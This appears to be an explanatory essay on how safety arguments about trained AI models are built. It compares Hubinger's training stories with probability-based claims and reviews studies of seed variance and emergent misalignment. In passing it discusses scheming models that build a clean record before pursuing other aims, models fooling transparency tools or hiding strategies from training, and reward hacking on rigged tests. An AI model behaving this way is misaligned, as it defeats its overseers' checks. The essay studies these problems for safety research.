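# Whether favorable odds over training outcomes can replace a universally safe training goal

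## How a training goal is used to argue that a model will be safe

AI safety research is largely a search for good reasons to believe that a machine learning system will do no harm once people use it. Such reasons are hard to find because engineers do not write the rules a neural network follows. They choose an architecture (the network's layout, with up to many billions of adjustable numbers called weights), a body of data, and an objective that scores the network's outputs. A training procedure then changes the weights in small steps until the scores are good. The result is a program, called a model, that nobody can simply read through to see whether it is safe.

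Anyone who argues that a model is safe has to reason about its training. A developer can describe the model she hopes to get, in enough detail that any model fitting the description would be safe, and then give reasons to expect that training will produce such a model. Or she can skip the description and argue that most of the models her training might plausibly produce would be safe, whether or not they work alike. Researchers disagree about whether such favorable odds can replace the description. The first approach has a worked-out theory, the "training stories" framework, which Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher now at the AI company Anthropic, published in 2021.

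### What training leaves open

Training data cover a limited set of situations. Many different networks can give the right output in all of them, so the developer can't tell from the data alone which of those networks training has produced. For example, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to label strings of parentheses true or false. Two rules could produce the labels. The counting rule makes a string true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, at every point reading from left to right, there have been at least as many opening parentheses as closing ones. The string "(())" passes both rules, while ")(" passes only the counting rule. Each of the million training strings either passed both rules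 or failed both, and every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of that kind.

Then the researchers tested the models on a thousand strings where the rules disagree. Some models followed the counting rule and others followed the nesting rule. A small group instead labeled a string true if it began with an opening parenthesis. That shortcut mislabels half of the false strings in the training data, so these models must have used it only on unfamiliar strings.

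Inductive bias is the tendency of a training process to find some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Networks with a single layer never learned nesting. Networks with two or three layers learned either nesting or counting, depending on their settings and on the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Weight decay, a routine penalty that keeps the weights small, pushed two-layer networks towards nesting and three-layer networks towards counting. The rule that came out as "simple" therefore changed with the number of layers, so some care is needed with the phrase "a preference for simple solutions", which people often use to describe inductive bias.

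Models that perform alike on familiar data can differ on unfamiliar data in working systems too, not just in toy problems such as strings of parentheses. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model six times on the same 460 hours of speech, changing only the seed. The six models' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out recordings from the same collection, but differed by up to 8.57 points on a different collection. The run that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on the unfamiliar ones. All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed could change little beyond the order of the training examples and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training. More data, and more varied data, reduced but did not eliminate the seed's effect on the team's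 fairness measures.

Ginjala and colleagues use the term "underspecification", from earlier work by Alexander D'Amour and others, to mean that models that satisfy a training objective equally well can behave differently outside the training conditions. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) describes the same problem in medical imaging. A developer therefore cannot tell which of these models she has from good test scores on familiar cases.

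### The parts of a training story

Hubinger developed the idea of training stories from an earlier comparison of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. Some proposals did not fit the criteria used in that comparison, and the criteria helped identify open questions but not what would have to be true for a given proposal to work. A training story sets out those conditions. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner (2022) quotes Hubinger's definition of a training story as a story of "how you think training is going to go" and of the sort of model that results. Each story is about a training setup, which Hubinger defines as everything that happens before the model can meaningfully affect the world.

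In the training goal, the developer describes the model she hopes for. In the training rationale, she explains why she expects the training setup to produce it. Each has two components, which Hubinger illustrates with a network that learns to recognize cats in pictures.

The goal begins with a specification, which describes how the wanted model works. The cat classifier, for example, should recognize cats by the same sort of visual rules of thumb that people use. The second part, desirability, explains why any model that fits the specification would be safe and do its job well. For the cat classifier, the reason is roughly that visual rules of thumb contain nothing that makes plans, so a classifier made of them has no aim for which it could take drastic action. Hubinger contrasts it with a classifier that is an agent and values classifying cats for its own sake. Such an agent could label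 the training pictures just as well, but given the chance, it might also do many other things to secure a steady supply of cats to classify.

The desirability claim is that every model that meets the training goal is safe. A later reader of Hubinger's essay stated the claim in this universal form and called it a high bar. That is fair, because a single unsafe model that meets the goal would refute the claim.

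The rationale begins with constraints, the conditions that any result of the setup must satisfy. The model has to run on the chosen architecture, and if training continues until no errors remain, it has to label every training picture correctly. The developer must show that the model she wants can satisfy these constraints. But the cat-loving agent may satisfy them too, so she also needs nudges, which are reasons why training will favor her model over the others that fit. Nudges are often claims about inductive bias, such as the claim that a set of visual rules of thumb is a simpler way to get the labels right than a planner that likes cats. In the parenthesis experiment, both rules satisfied the constraints, and depth and weight decay were the nudges. The seed could still change the result, which is a reason to think of nudges as changing the odds more than determining the outcome.

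A training story also makes claims that can turn out false, and at least part of this one did. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) challenged the common view that convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, recognize objects by their shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) reopened the question. According to *New Study Challenges Long-Held Assumption About How AI "Sees" Images*, from the Berlin institute BIFOLD, the earlier test inferred what a network relies on from what it preferred in hybrid pictures. Burgert's team instead suppressed shape, texture and color under controlled conditions, and found that the networks rely mainly on local shape features.

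Seven years later, researchers were still correcting a basic description of how an image classifier works. Yet nobody concluded from either paper that cat classifiers are dangerous. Neither human-like vision nor a reliance on texture and local shape involves planning, so the model could miss its specification and still be harmless. Hubinger would like to make this kind of reasoning rigorous with a sensitivity analysis, which would estimate how far a developer will miss the training goal if her rationale is wrong in a particular way.

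### Why the goal describes a mechanism

Hubinger wants a mechanistic specification, one that describes how a model arrives at its outputs. A description of the outputs alone, such as "labels cats correctly", fits both the rule-of-thumb classifier and the agent as long as they give the same outputs. Proposals to make AI systems cooperative by rewarding cooperation in training likewise specify a behavior, but not the inner workings that would sustain it outside training.

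Hubinger (2025) argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that people can find and fix a model's faults by trial and error as long as they can read a record of what it did and see whether it was bad. That check becomes unreliable when a system is smarter than its overseers. Developers would then have to predict how the model will generalize, meaning how it will behave in situations unlike those of its training.

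The parenthesis experiment offers some evidence that examining a model's internals helps with such predictions. Using only familiar strings, Li and colleagues examined attention heads, the components that set how much a network draws on each position in a string. Some heads singled out positions where the closing parentheses so far outnumbered the opening ones. Networks with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. But when the researchers flattened the attention patterns, networks with one common type of these heads followed the rule better, so the patterns had been hindering the behavior they predicted.

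This is a better reason to want information about a model's internals than to require an explanation of the mechanism. The forecast was correct without a correct causal account, and the natural guess at the mechanism was wrong even in networks of no more than three layers. But the forecast relied on many trained networks whose behavior on unfamiliar strings the researchers could check. Developers of the largest models cannot train hundreds of copies to learn such a pattern first.

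Hubinger wants the developer to specify the training goal in as much detail as she can, but accepts that she will rarely come near the detail she would need to program the model by hand. He thinks it is easier to argue that training will reach a goal when the goal is natural for the inductive biases of the training process, and when it corresponds to features that researchers know how to look for, preferably in pieces they can check one by one. In his view, these properties matter more than the goal's generality, even though more models would satisfy a vaguer goal.

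One of his larger examples is a proposal called microscope AI. Developers would train a network purely to predict a large and varied body of data, then study the network to find out what it has learned about the world. The training goal is a pure predictor that uses concepts people can understand and does no planning of its own. Developers would hope that a bias towards simplicity steers training towards such a model. They would also use transparency tools, which are methods for reading a network's internal workings, so that they could halt training if planning appeared.

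Setting the proposal out like this makes its weak points easier to find. The data describe people who make plans, and a network that predicts planners well may learn to plan. If developers discard every model that the tools flag, they may also end up with one that plans and fools the tools. Even so, Hubinger sees an advantage in such tools over a rationale that rests on inductive bias alone, because that rationale has to be right before training begins and gives developers no way to check it during training.

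### Outer and inner alignment, and proposals without a story

Earlier writing on AI safety often divides the problem into outer and inner alignment, which in Hubinger's framework is one kind of training story. Its training goal is a model that optimizes for the loss or reward function, the formula that scores the model during training. Outer alignment is the problem of finding a function for which that goal would be desirable, and inner alignment is the problem of constructing a rationale for how training would produce such a model. If the reward is for getting gold coins, the goal is an agent that cares about gold coins for their own sake. In the cat story, by contrast, nobody is aiming for a classifier that wants a low loss. Turner quotes Hubinger as saying that the "biggest mistake" in the terminology was to assume one route to alignment, in which developers first look for a loss function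 that captures what they want and then aim for a model that optimizes it. By 2025 Hubinger was using the terms more loosely, with outer alignment meaning the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment meaning the problem of getting models to behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check.

Hubinger does not claim that every route to safety is a training story. His framework excludes systems that involve no training, efforts to persuade people not to build dangerous AI, and proposals for gaining confidence in a trained model without a mechanistic story about what the model is doing. A claim about odds also falls outside the framework, because it concerns the whole range of models that a training setup might plausibly produce, and someone can hold that nearly all of them would be safe without being able to say how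 any of them works.

Proponents of specified goals hold that a claim of favorable odds is empty until someone says how the wanted model works, because otherwise nobody could estimate or check the odds. Critics reply that it is wrong to demand that every model fitting a description be safe, and that it is enough if most of the plausible outcomes are. Turner, who likes the training stories framework, gives the critics some support by denying that an AI's values must match an objective exactly. Hubinger now asks for as large a buffer as possible around the training goal because, he argues, some forces in a complex training process will always push the model the wrong way.

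## The universal safety claim and the claim about odds, stated exactly

G stands for "the model meets the training goal". The universal safety claim is that every model for which G is true is safe. The claim sets no condition on how the model was produced. For example, if every cat classifier that consists of visual rules of thumb is safe, then such a classifier is safe however it was made. The claim also covers models that no training process would ever produce.

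The claim about odds refers to training but doesn't require a description of the model. The outcome distribution gives the probabilities of the different models that a training setup might produce, though these probabilities can be understood in more than one way. The claim is that a model drawn from this distribution is safe with a probability above some threshold, such as 0.99. With that threshold, the distribution may include unsafe models as long as their probabilities add up to less than 0.01.

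### One formula for both claims

Every model either meets G or misses it, so the probability of getting a safe model is a sum of two products:

P(safe) = P(G) × P(safe given G) + P(not G) × P(safe given not G)

P(G) is the probability that training reaches the goal, and P(safe given G) is the probability that the resulting model is safe when training reaches the goal. The second product covers cases where training misses the goal.

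If the universal safety claim is true, P(safe given G) is 1, so the first product is P(G). The second product can't be negative, so P(safe) is at least P(G), even if every model that misses the goal is dangerous.

Proponents of specified goals therefore also need an argument about odds. Even if every G model is safe, the developer still has to show in the training rationale that P(G) is high. If she can only show that it is 0.30, her lower bound for safety is 0.30. Any doubt about the universal claim lowers that bound further. Suppose she is 95% sure that training will reach the goal and 90% sure that the universal claim is true. In the worst case, the two failures never occur together, so her argument supports only 85% confidence that the model is safe.

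Software engineers reached the same formula in a different way. Random testing can measure a program's failure rate down to about one in ten thousand, which is not low enough for aircraft. Bev Littlewood, who studies software reliability, suggested instead estimating the probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long people use it. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, splits the probability of failure into a term for perfect programs, which is zero, and a term for imperfect ones. If one assumes, very pessimistically, that an imperfect program always fails, the probability of failure is at most the probability that the program is imperfect. This is the bound above with "perfect" in place of "meets G".

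Rushby also distinguishes a correct program, which meets its requirements, from a perfect one, whose requirements were also the right ones. For a trained model, meeting G corresponds to correctness, and the universal safety claim is the judgment that G was the right requirement. Rushby thinks wrong requirements are probably the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems, which is a reason to be suspicious of arguments that a goal is desirable. The comparison may not carry over to AI, though, because aircraft engineers can make a program meet its requirements far more reliably than AI developers can train a model to fit a description.

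### Two worked cases

With invented numbers, one can compare a narrow goal that supports the universal claim with a loose goal that does not.

| | Narrow goal | Loose goal |
|---|---|---|
| P(G) | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| P(safe given G) | 1 | 0.97 |
| P(safe given not G) | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| P(safe) | 0.30 + 0.63 = 0.93 | 0.9215 + 0.01 ≈ 0.93 |
| Lower bound from the universal safety claim | 0.30 | none |

With the narrow goal, the model will be safe with probability 0.93, but the developer can certify only 0.30. The remaining 0.63 is the probability of getting a model that doesn't fit her description but is safe anyway, like the image classifiers that turned out not to see as people do. She can accept that such models exist, but she has no argument about them.

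The 0.30 measures what the developer has shown, not how safe the model is. To raise it, she needs evidence about the models that miss the goal. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) answers a similar complaint, about a method that can return a bound of zero, by saying that the method can only be as conservative as the assessor's limited beliefs and observations allow.

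With the loose goal, 3% of the models that fit the description are unsafe, so the universal claim is false, but P(safe) is still about 0.93. A developer can therefore give up the universal claim and still use the description. If she can show that P(G) is 0.95 and that P(safe given G) is 0.97, she has shown that P(safe) is at least 0.92 without knowing anything about the models that miss the goal.

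With the narrow goal, the 0.07 probability of an unsafe model comes entirely from models that miss the goal. With the loose goal, about 0.03 comes from models that meet the goal and 0.04 from models that miss it. This difference matters if the developer can tell, after training, whether her model meets the goal. With the narrow goal, she could keep retraining until a model met it, which would take a little over three runs on average, and that model would certainly be safe. With the loose goal, the same procedure would give her a model that is safe with probability 0.97.

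The universal claim is therefore much more useful to a developer who has a reliable test for G. Its usefulness falls quickly as the test becomes less reliable. If the test passes every G model but also one in ten of the others, only about four in five of the models that pass will meet the narrow goal.

### The trivial goal

Suppose the training goal is just "a safe model". Every model that meets it is safe by definition, so the universal safety claim is trivially true. But P(G) then equals P(safe), and P(safe given not G) is zero, so the formula reduces to P(safe) = P(safe). To show that training will reach this goal, the rationale alone would have to show that the model will be safe, which was the original question.

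Hubinger's requirement that a goal specify a mechanism rules this goal out, because "safe" describes only what a model does or doesn't do. Once the goal describes a mechanism, a developer has to argue that the mechanism is desirable, as with the cat classifier. Mentioning a mechanism isn't enough, because a developer could write "a model whose internal workings make it safe", which is just as empty. A reasonable test is whether someone could, in principle, find out that a model meets G without first finding out whether it is safe.

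Some proposals come close to the trivial goal. *Evaluating OpenAI's alignment plans using training stories* reconstructs a plan to build a language model that works as an AI alignment researcher. The training goal is a system that has no goals of its own and is useful only for alignment research. The model would be safe because it could do nothing else and would not be pursuing anything. This training goal isn't empty, since "has no goals" is at least a claim about the inside of the model. But it excludes more or less exactly what people fear, so the argument that it is desirable is very short. The hard question is about the rationale. Research involves a lot of planning, so why would training a system to do it produce one that pursues no goals?

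*A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories* finds a similar gap in STEM AI, a proposal to confine a system to science, engineering and mathematics. The restriction gives the system less occasion to think about people it could deceive, but this only weakly discourages deception, and the proposal still leaves open how the model is supposed to work.

Littlewood's "perfect program" is itself a trivial goal, because by definition it never fails. Engineers can use it because they have separate evidence for P(G). They review the requirements and the code, trace each to the other, and sometimes prove that the code meets its specification. Even so, Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, reserve the claim of perfection for a component that is extremely simple and that engineers have analyzed extensively. For a conventional component,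 which they presume to contain faults, they accept only a claim about how rarely it fails. A large neural network is nothing like the simple component, so developers who want to claim that it will never do harm need a substitute for that analysis. Hubinger proposes using a description of the network's mechanism.

### A tight goal or a likely one

Adding detail to a training goal narrows the set of models that meet it. If every model that met the old goal was safe, every model that meets the new one is safe too, so tightening the goal can only help the universal claim. But it can't raise P(G), the probability that training produces a model that meets the goal. If it lowers P(G), the rationale becomes harder to defend.

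The computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for deferential AI is a good example. *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories* describes its training goal as a model that represents a person's preferences internally, pursues them, and is uncertain about what they are. This uncertainty gives the model a reason to defer when the person corrects it or shuts it off. The objection is that the model seems to stop deferring once it understands people accurately enough. If safety depends on deference, some models that fit the description would then be unsafe. The developer could repair the universal claim by adding "and remains uncertain enough to defer" to the goal, but she would then have to explain why training would leave a model uncertain about human preferences when learning them would help it do its job.

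Detail that excludes no unsafe models makes a training goal harder to reach with no gain in safety. A developer who adds "and has exactly forty layers" to her description of a cat classifier makes the goal harder to reach and probably rules out nothing dangerous. If she specified every weight, she would only have to defend a single network, but training would practically never produce it. If she instead loosened the goal as far as the universal claim allows, it would become "a safe model", which gives the highest possible lower bound but doesn't help her establish it.

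For the same reason, a goal that training is more likely to reach isn't always better. Suppose training reaches a loose goal with probability 0.95, but the developer can show only that the probability is at least 0.20. She would do better with a narrower goal that training reaches with probability 0.80, if she can show that the probability is at least 0.75. This is consistent with Hubinger's view that a goal's generality is not what matters most.

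### Every model and every situation

So far "safe" has been a simple yes or no. But it could mean that a model behaves acceptably in every situation it could meet, or only in nearly all of them. The universal safety claim covers every model that meets the goal and is compatible with either standard, so someone can want a universally safe training goal without requiring a model that never makes a mistake.

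A training setup could produce one of a hundred models with equal probability. In one version, 93 of the models behave acceptably in every situation and the other 7 in none. In another version, all hundred behave acceptably in 93% of situations. The average over models and situations is 93% in both versions. But if the resulting model faces a hundred situations, with independent chances of failure, the probability that it never fails is 0.93 in the first version and less than 0.001 in the second.

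Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the general formula. If p is the probability that a program has no faults, and f is the probability that a faulty program fails on any one use, then

P(no failure in n uses) = p + (1 − p) × (1 − f)ⁿ

The first term doesn't depend on n, so the probability of no failure never falls below it, however long people use the program. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows. With p at 0.9 and f at 0.001, the probability of no failure is about 0.94 after a thousand uses and barely above 0.90 after ten thousand.

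Certifiers and the public also want some assurance about the second term, in case the software does have faults. Rushby and colleagues suggest that this assurance can come from operating experience. Regulators could approve an aircraft on evidence that covers only its first six months, when few are flying, and then use the record from those months to justify flying a larger fleet for the next six.

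Critics of precise goals could borrow this idea, because it yields evidence about systems that failed to match the description. But the formula treats each use as independent, so a faulty program would tend to show its faults at a steady rate. A scheming model, meaning one that behaves well in training or testing in order to pursue other aims later, could build up a spotless record first.

Someone can also keep the universal claim over models and relax the standard over situations. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, do this in a sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Their system does AI research inside an AI company. Developers train it through debates, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge decides who wins. The argument rests on four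 claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to an equilibrium of the debate game, where neither side could gain much by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The claim that training reaches an equilibrium is part of the rationale. The claim about mistakes is universal over models, since it covers every equilibrium, but it allows failures in some situations. The training goal here isn't mechanistic, because whether a system is at equilibrium depends on how well it plays, whatever goes on inside it. The goal isn't trivial either, because the definition of equilibrium doesn't mention honesty or safety. So Hubinger's demand for a mechanism may not be the only way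 to exclude the trivial goal.

How many errors are tolerable depends on what each can do. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as it could be, and ask how many the system would need to sabotage the research. If one action in a thousand is bad and a run lasts a thousand actions, developers should expect about one bad action, which is tolerable if sabotage takes ten but not if it takes one. The sketch therefore confines the system to an offline data center that developers reset after each run. The claims about continued training and about harmless errors both fail where a few errors could do great damage. Buhl and colleagues also don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind. One major gap is that nobody knows how to make sure a model isn't avoiding certain strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced.

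A safety claim also depends on which situations it covers. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith rejects the standard that an AI must be one people would gladly give almost arbitrary power. That standard would require good behavior even in situations that developers could avoid creating. Turner similarly denies that every influence on an AI's decisions has to be robust in every situation.

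This distinction does not depend on formal proof, since a universal claim can rest on an informal argument, as in the story of the cat classifier, and a mathematician can prove a statement about error rates. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that formal verification gives a 100% guarantee only under specified assumptions, and that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. Whether the assumptions hold is itself a matter of probability. With verified software, Rushby worries mainly that the formal statement may fail to express what the engineers meant. For the small, simple programs he has in mind, he thinks careful checking could reduce that risk to about one in ten thousand.

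### What each side has to show

To make their case, proponents of specified goals need a description that doesn't presuppose safety and an argument that every model fitting it is safe. They also need either evidence that P(G) is as high as the stakes require or a reliable way to check a trained model against the description. To defeat the critics, they must also show that nobody can support a high P(safe) without such a description.

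Critics need positive evidence that P(safe) is high. Pointing out that the universal claim is stronger than safety requires adds little to their case, because proponents can agree. For the narrow goal, critics need evidence for the 0.90, which is about models described only as having missed the goal. Proponents can't refute a claim about odds by describing one unsafe model that training might produce. They have to argue that training would produce that model, or others as bad, too often.

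## What the odds are odds of, and how high they must be

The formulas above take the probability of each training outcome as given. In practice, a developer trains one large model at a time, and that model is either safe or it isn't. So a critic who says that most of the models that training might plausibly produce would be safe has to say what they are counting, which could be training runs, training setups, or possibilities that a person can't rule out. An argument that supports one of these readings may not support the others.

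### Runs, setups and beliefs

Suppose a developer chooses one training setup. With enough money, she could run it a thousand times, changing only the random seed. The share of those runs that produce safe models, called the seed share, is a fact about her setup even if no one measures it.

She could also have chosen different data, a different objective or a different order of training stages. The setup share is the share of safe models across all the setups that a developer might use. It depends on which setups one counts and how one weights them. The share across everything that AI companies might try will differ from the share across what the most careful company might try. Developers also don't pick setups at random. If 90% of plausible setups give safe models, but the setups that give the most capable models are mostly among the other 10%, a developer who picks a setup for capability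 is likely to get an unsafe model.

The odds could also be the developer's credence, her degree of belief that the next model will be safe, given what she knows about training. It might be 50% just because she has no idea. If she is consistent, her credence equals the average of the seed shares she considers possible, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is. If she thinks her setup has a 95% chance of always working and a 5% chance of never working, she should be 95% confident in the next model, even though she is certain that the seed share is either 100% or 0%.

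Critics and proponents can therefore both be right. Suppose a critic says that training will go well with a probability of 95%, and a proponent answers that there is no such probability because the method either gives models the right dispositions or it doesn't. The critic is reporting a credence, while the proponent is denying that 95% is the seed share, the proportion of random seeds that would give safe models. In other cases the critic is the one talking about the seed share. If 99 of 100 runs of a setup give safe models, the critic has good evidence about that setup's seed share. The proponent can accept this evidence and still doubt that the developer's next setup, with a larger model and longer tasks, will do as well.

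One exchange combined two readings in a single number. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In a review of the book, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave a 70% chance that ordinary training, such as training on people's ratings of a model's answers, will avoid catastrophic misalignment. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the claim with the blogger's agreement as a 70% chance that, if people build AIs that could seize power, "the large majority of these AIs" will be aligned with humanity and so pose no existential threat.

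That is a 70% credence that a large majority of AIs will be aligned. It leaves a 30% chance that the share is too low, and even in the good case a minority of AIs would not be aligned. Harms replies that a single power-hungry system might be enough, for instance by holding humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill all organic life. The blogger could therefore be wrong about the threat even if a large majority of AIs are aligned.

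### Failures that repeat and failures that don't

A 95% credence also leaves open whether failures are independent across runs or shared by all of them. This matters when a developer trains more than one model. If each run has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in ten runs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If there is instead a 5% chance that the method always fails and a 95% chance that it never does, the chance of at least one failure stays at 5% however many models she trains. But in that case, if the first model is unsafe, retraining won't help, because all the later ones will be unsafe too.

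There are cases in between. F stands for the proportion of runs that fail with a given setup, which the developer doesn't know. Then

P(at least one failure in n runs) = 1 − E[(1 − F)ⁿ]

where E is the average over the values of F she considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. Here are three states of belief that all give the first model a 5% chance of failing:

| | F is 5% | 10% chance that F is 50%, otherwise 0 | 5% chance that F is 100%, otherwise 0 |
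|---|---|---|---|
| First model fails | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| At least one of ten fails | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| All ten fail | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| Next model fails, if the first did | 5% | 50% | 100% |

A developer should choose between these based on whether she would notice a failure in time. If she can recognize an unsafe model before anyone uses it, she should prefer independent failures, because she can use more computing time to train another model. A failure common to all runs would leave her with no safe model until she found a different method. If she can't recognize an unsafe model, and one is enough to do the harm, she should prefer the common failure, because ten releases with independent failures carry eight times the risk.

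The same arithmetic applies to safety measures that back each other up. Bentham's Bulldog arrives at a 2.6% risk of extinction or permanent loss of control by multiplying five numbers:

- a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents
- a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them
- a 30% chance that better methods fail too
- a 40% chance that nobody catches the problem and shuts the systems down
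- an 80% chance that the AIs are able to defeat humanity

Harms objects that the blogger has already counted some of his hopes for the better methods, such as directing a model's drives through reinforcement learning, under ordinary training, which has failed by that point in the argument. The blogger says he conditioned each number on the earlier failures. If he didn't, and the two kinds of alignment work succeed or fail together, one of the 30% factors drops out and the risk rises to 8.6%.

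Developers also run a very large number of copies of each trained model, and because the copies have the same weights, they share its dispositions. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model would scheme, and a company runs a million copies. Then there is a 95% chance that none of the copies would scheme and a 5% chance that all of them would. The expected number of schemers is 50,000, the same as if each copy were an independent draw, but independent draws would give about 50,000 schemers every time, along with about 950,000 good systems that could watch them.

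Copying one system is therefore safer than training a million independently if a single rogue system could do the harm, because at least one of the million would practically certainly be rogue. Copying is riskier if the harm requires many systems acting together, or if good systems would have stopped the bad ones.

Copies don't behave identically, since language models choose their words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that when only these random choices changed, a model's decision to refuse a harmful request flipped at an average rate of 7.8% at the least random setting and 19.4% at a more random one. These lapses vary from one conversation to the next, although a user can keep asking until one occurs. A model's settled aim to deceive its developers would not vary that way.

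### What repeated training runs show

When models are small enough, researchers can estimate a seed share by training many of them. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, did this with BERT, an early language model. They trained a hundred copies of one pretrained network to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small output layer and in the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, all hundred copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

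The researchers then used sentences on which a common shortcut fails. The shortcut is to answer yes whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

All hundred models also got the same 526 of the 9,815 ordinary test items wrong. If each model had erred independently on 16% of the items, there would almost certainly have been no item that all of them got wrong. Some of the 526 arguably have wrong labels, but others involve counting or everyday knowledge, which one would expect to be hard in every run.

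The models seem to have fallen into two groups depending on their seeds, so an average over all hundred would describe neither group well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which the models that coped with reused words and the models that relied on the shortcut lay in separate "basins", regions of low training error with higher error between them.

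In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues distinguish failures that depend on the random seed from structural failures, which every run shares. In a structural failure, the training data favor the wrong rule. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carry information from the doctor's examination, so a model that ignored them would have done worse in training, and changing the seed would not have stopped the model from relying on them. The failures that depend on the seed come from underspecification, which the researchers found in every application they tested, including medical imaging and predictions from health records.

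Comparing seeds can therefore reveal only one of these problems. If runs disagree about a case with one right answer, some of them are wrong, and the developer learns that her setup leaves the answer to chance. If they agree, they may all be right or all be wrong.

Rare outcomes are hard to find even when they do depend on the seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find colored objects in small mazes. A hundred learned to reach a yellow line on a black background. When later given a choice between a red line and a green one, some chose red and about as many chose green, apparently depending on whether they had learned to detect yellow from the image's red or green channel. Of another 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while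 still navigating well, so a sample of a hundred runs would probably not have included such an agent.

The training setup also changes the odds. The agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained on game levels where a coin lay at the far end, and many learned to run to the end and ignore the coin. This became less common as the researchers put the coin in a random place in more of the training levels.

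Studies of present-day language models use far fewer runs, but they measure behavior closer to what safety arguments are about. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five fine-tuning runs for each combination of model and dataset, with only the seed changed. Scores for harmful answers rose in every run, but the seed affected how much. In the most variable combination, which used a small Llama model, the final scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

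Other behavior depends more on luck. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured human-like biases in judgment with three seeds per model and found that some were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. *Why2Speak* (2026) ran training three times with each of two reward objectives and measured how much the model's behavior depended on its stated reasoning. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 when rewarding accuracy, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 when rewarding faithful reasoning. With only one run of each, either objective could have looked better.

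Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of seed and setup in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained three models on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and varied the proportion of Democratic answers in the data from none to all. They scored each model from 0 to 1 by how often it sided with the Democrats. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of the scores was between 0.012 and 0.076, depending on the model and the sequence of training methods. Changing the data moved one model's score from 0.00 to 0.99.

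So for these opinions, the setup mattered far more than the seed. It is less clear whether the scores measured opinions. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the training data usually reversed too, which suggests that the models had partly learned to prefer certain option numbers.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, where a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to misbehave more broadly. Jose and Stastny trained a 70-billion-parameter model on coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. In five runs where the model learned to cheat, misalignment scores ended between 0.25 and 0.36. Scores did not rise in runs where it never learned to cheat, so an average over all runs would have hidden the difference between the two groups.

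In a second setup, the model first read tens of thousands of documents that presented such cheating as acceptable. Jose and Stastny had hoped that this would keep the misbehavior from spreading. But the four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than any run without the documents. Changing the setup had a larger effect than changing the seed, and it increased the misbehavior. A developer who had been highly confident in the method because the reasoning behind it seemed sound would have been wrong about every run.

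It isn't obvious in advance which parts of a training setup matter. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that different learning schedules, which set the size of training steps over time, led to much the same misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers many more setups, combining eight models with thirteen datasets, and found that susceptibility varied a lot, with no clear relationship to model size. But each of the 104 combinations was run only once, so some of the variation may be due to the random seed.

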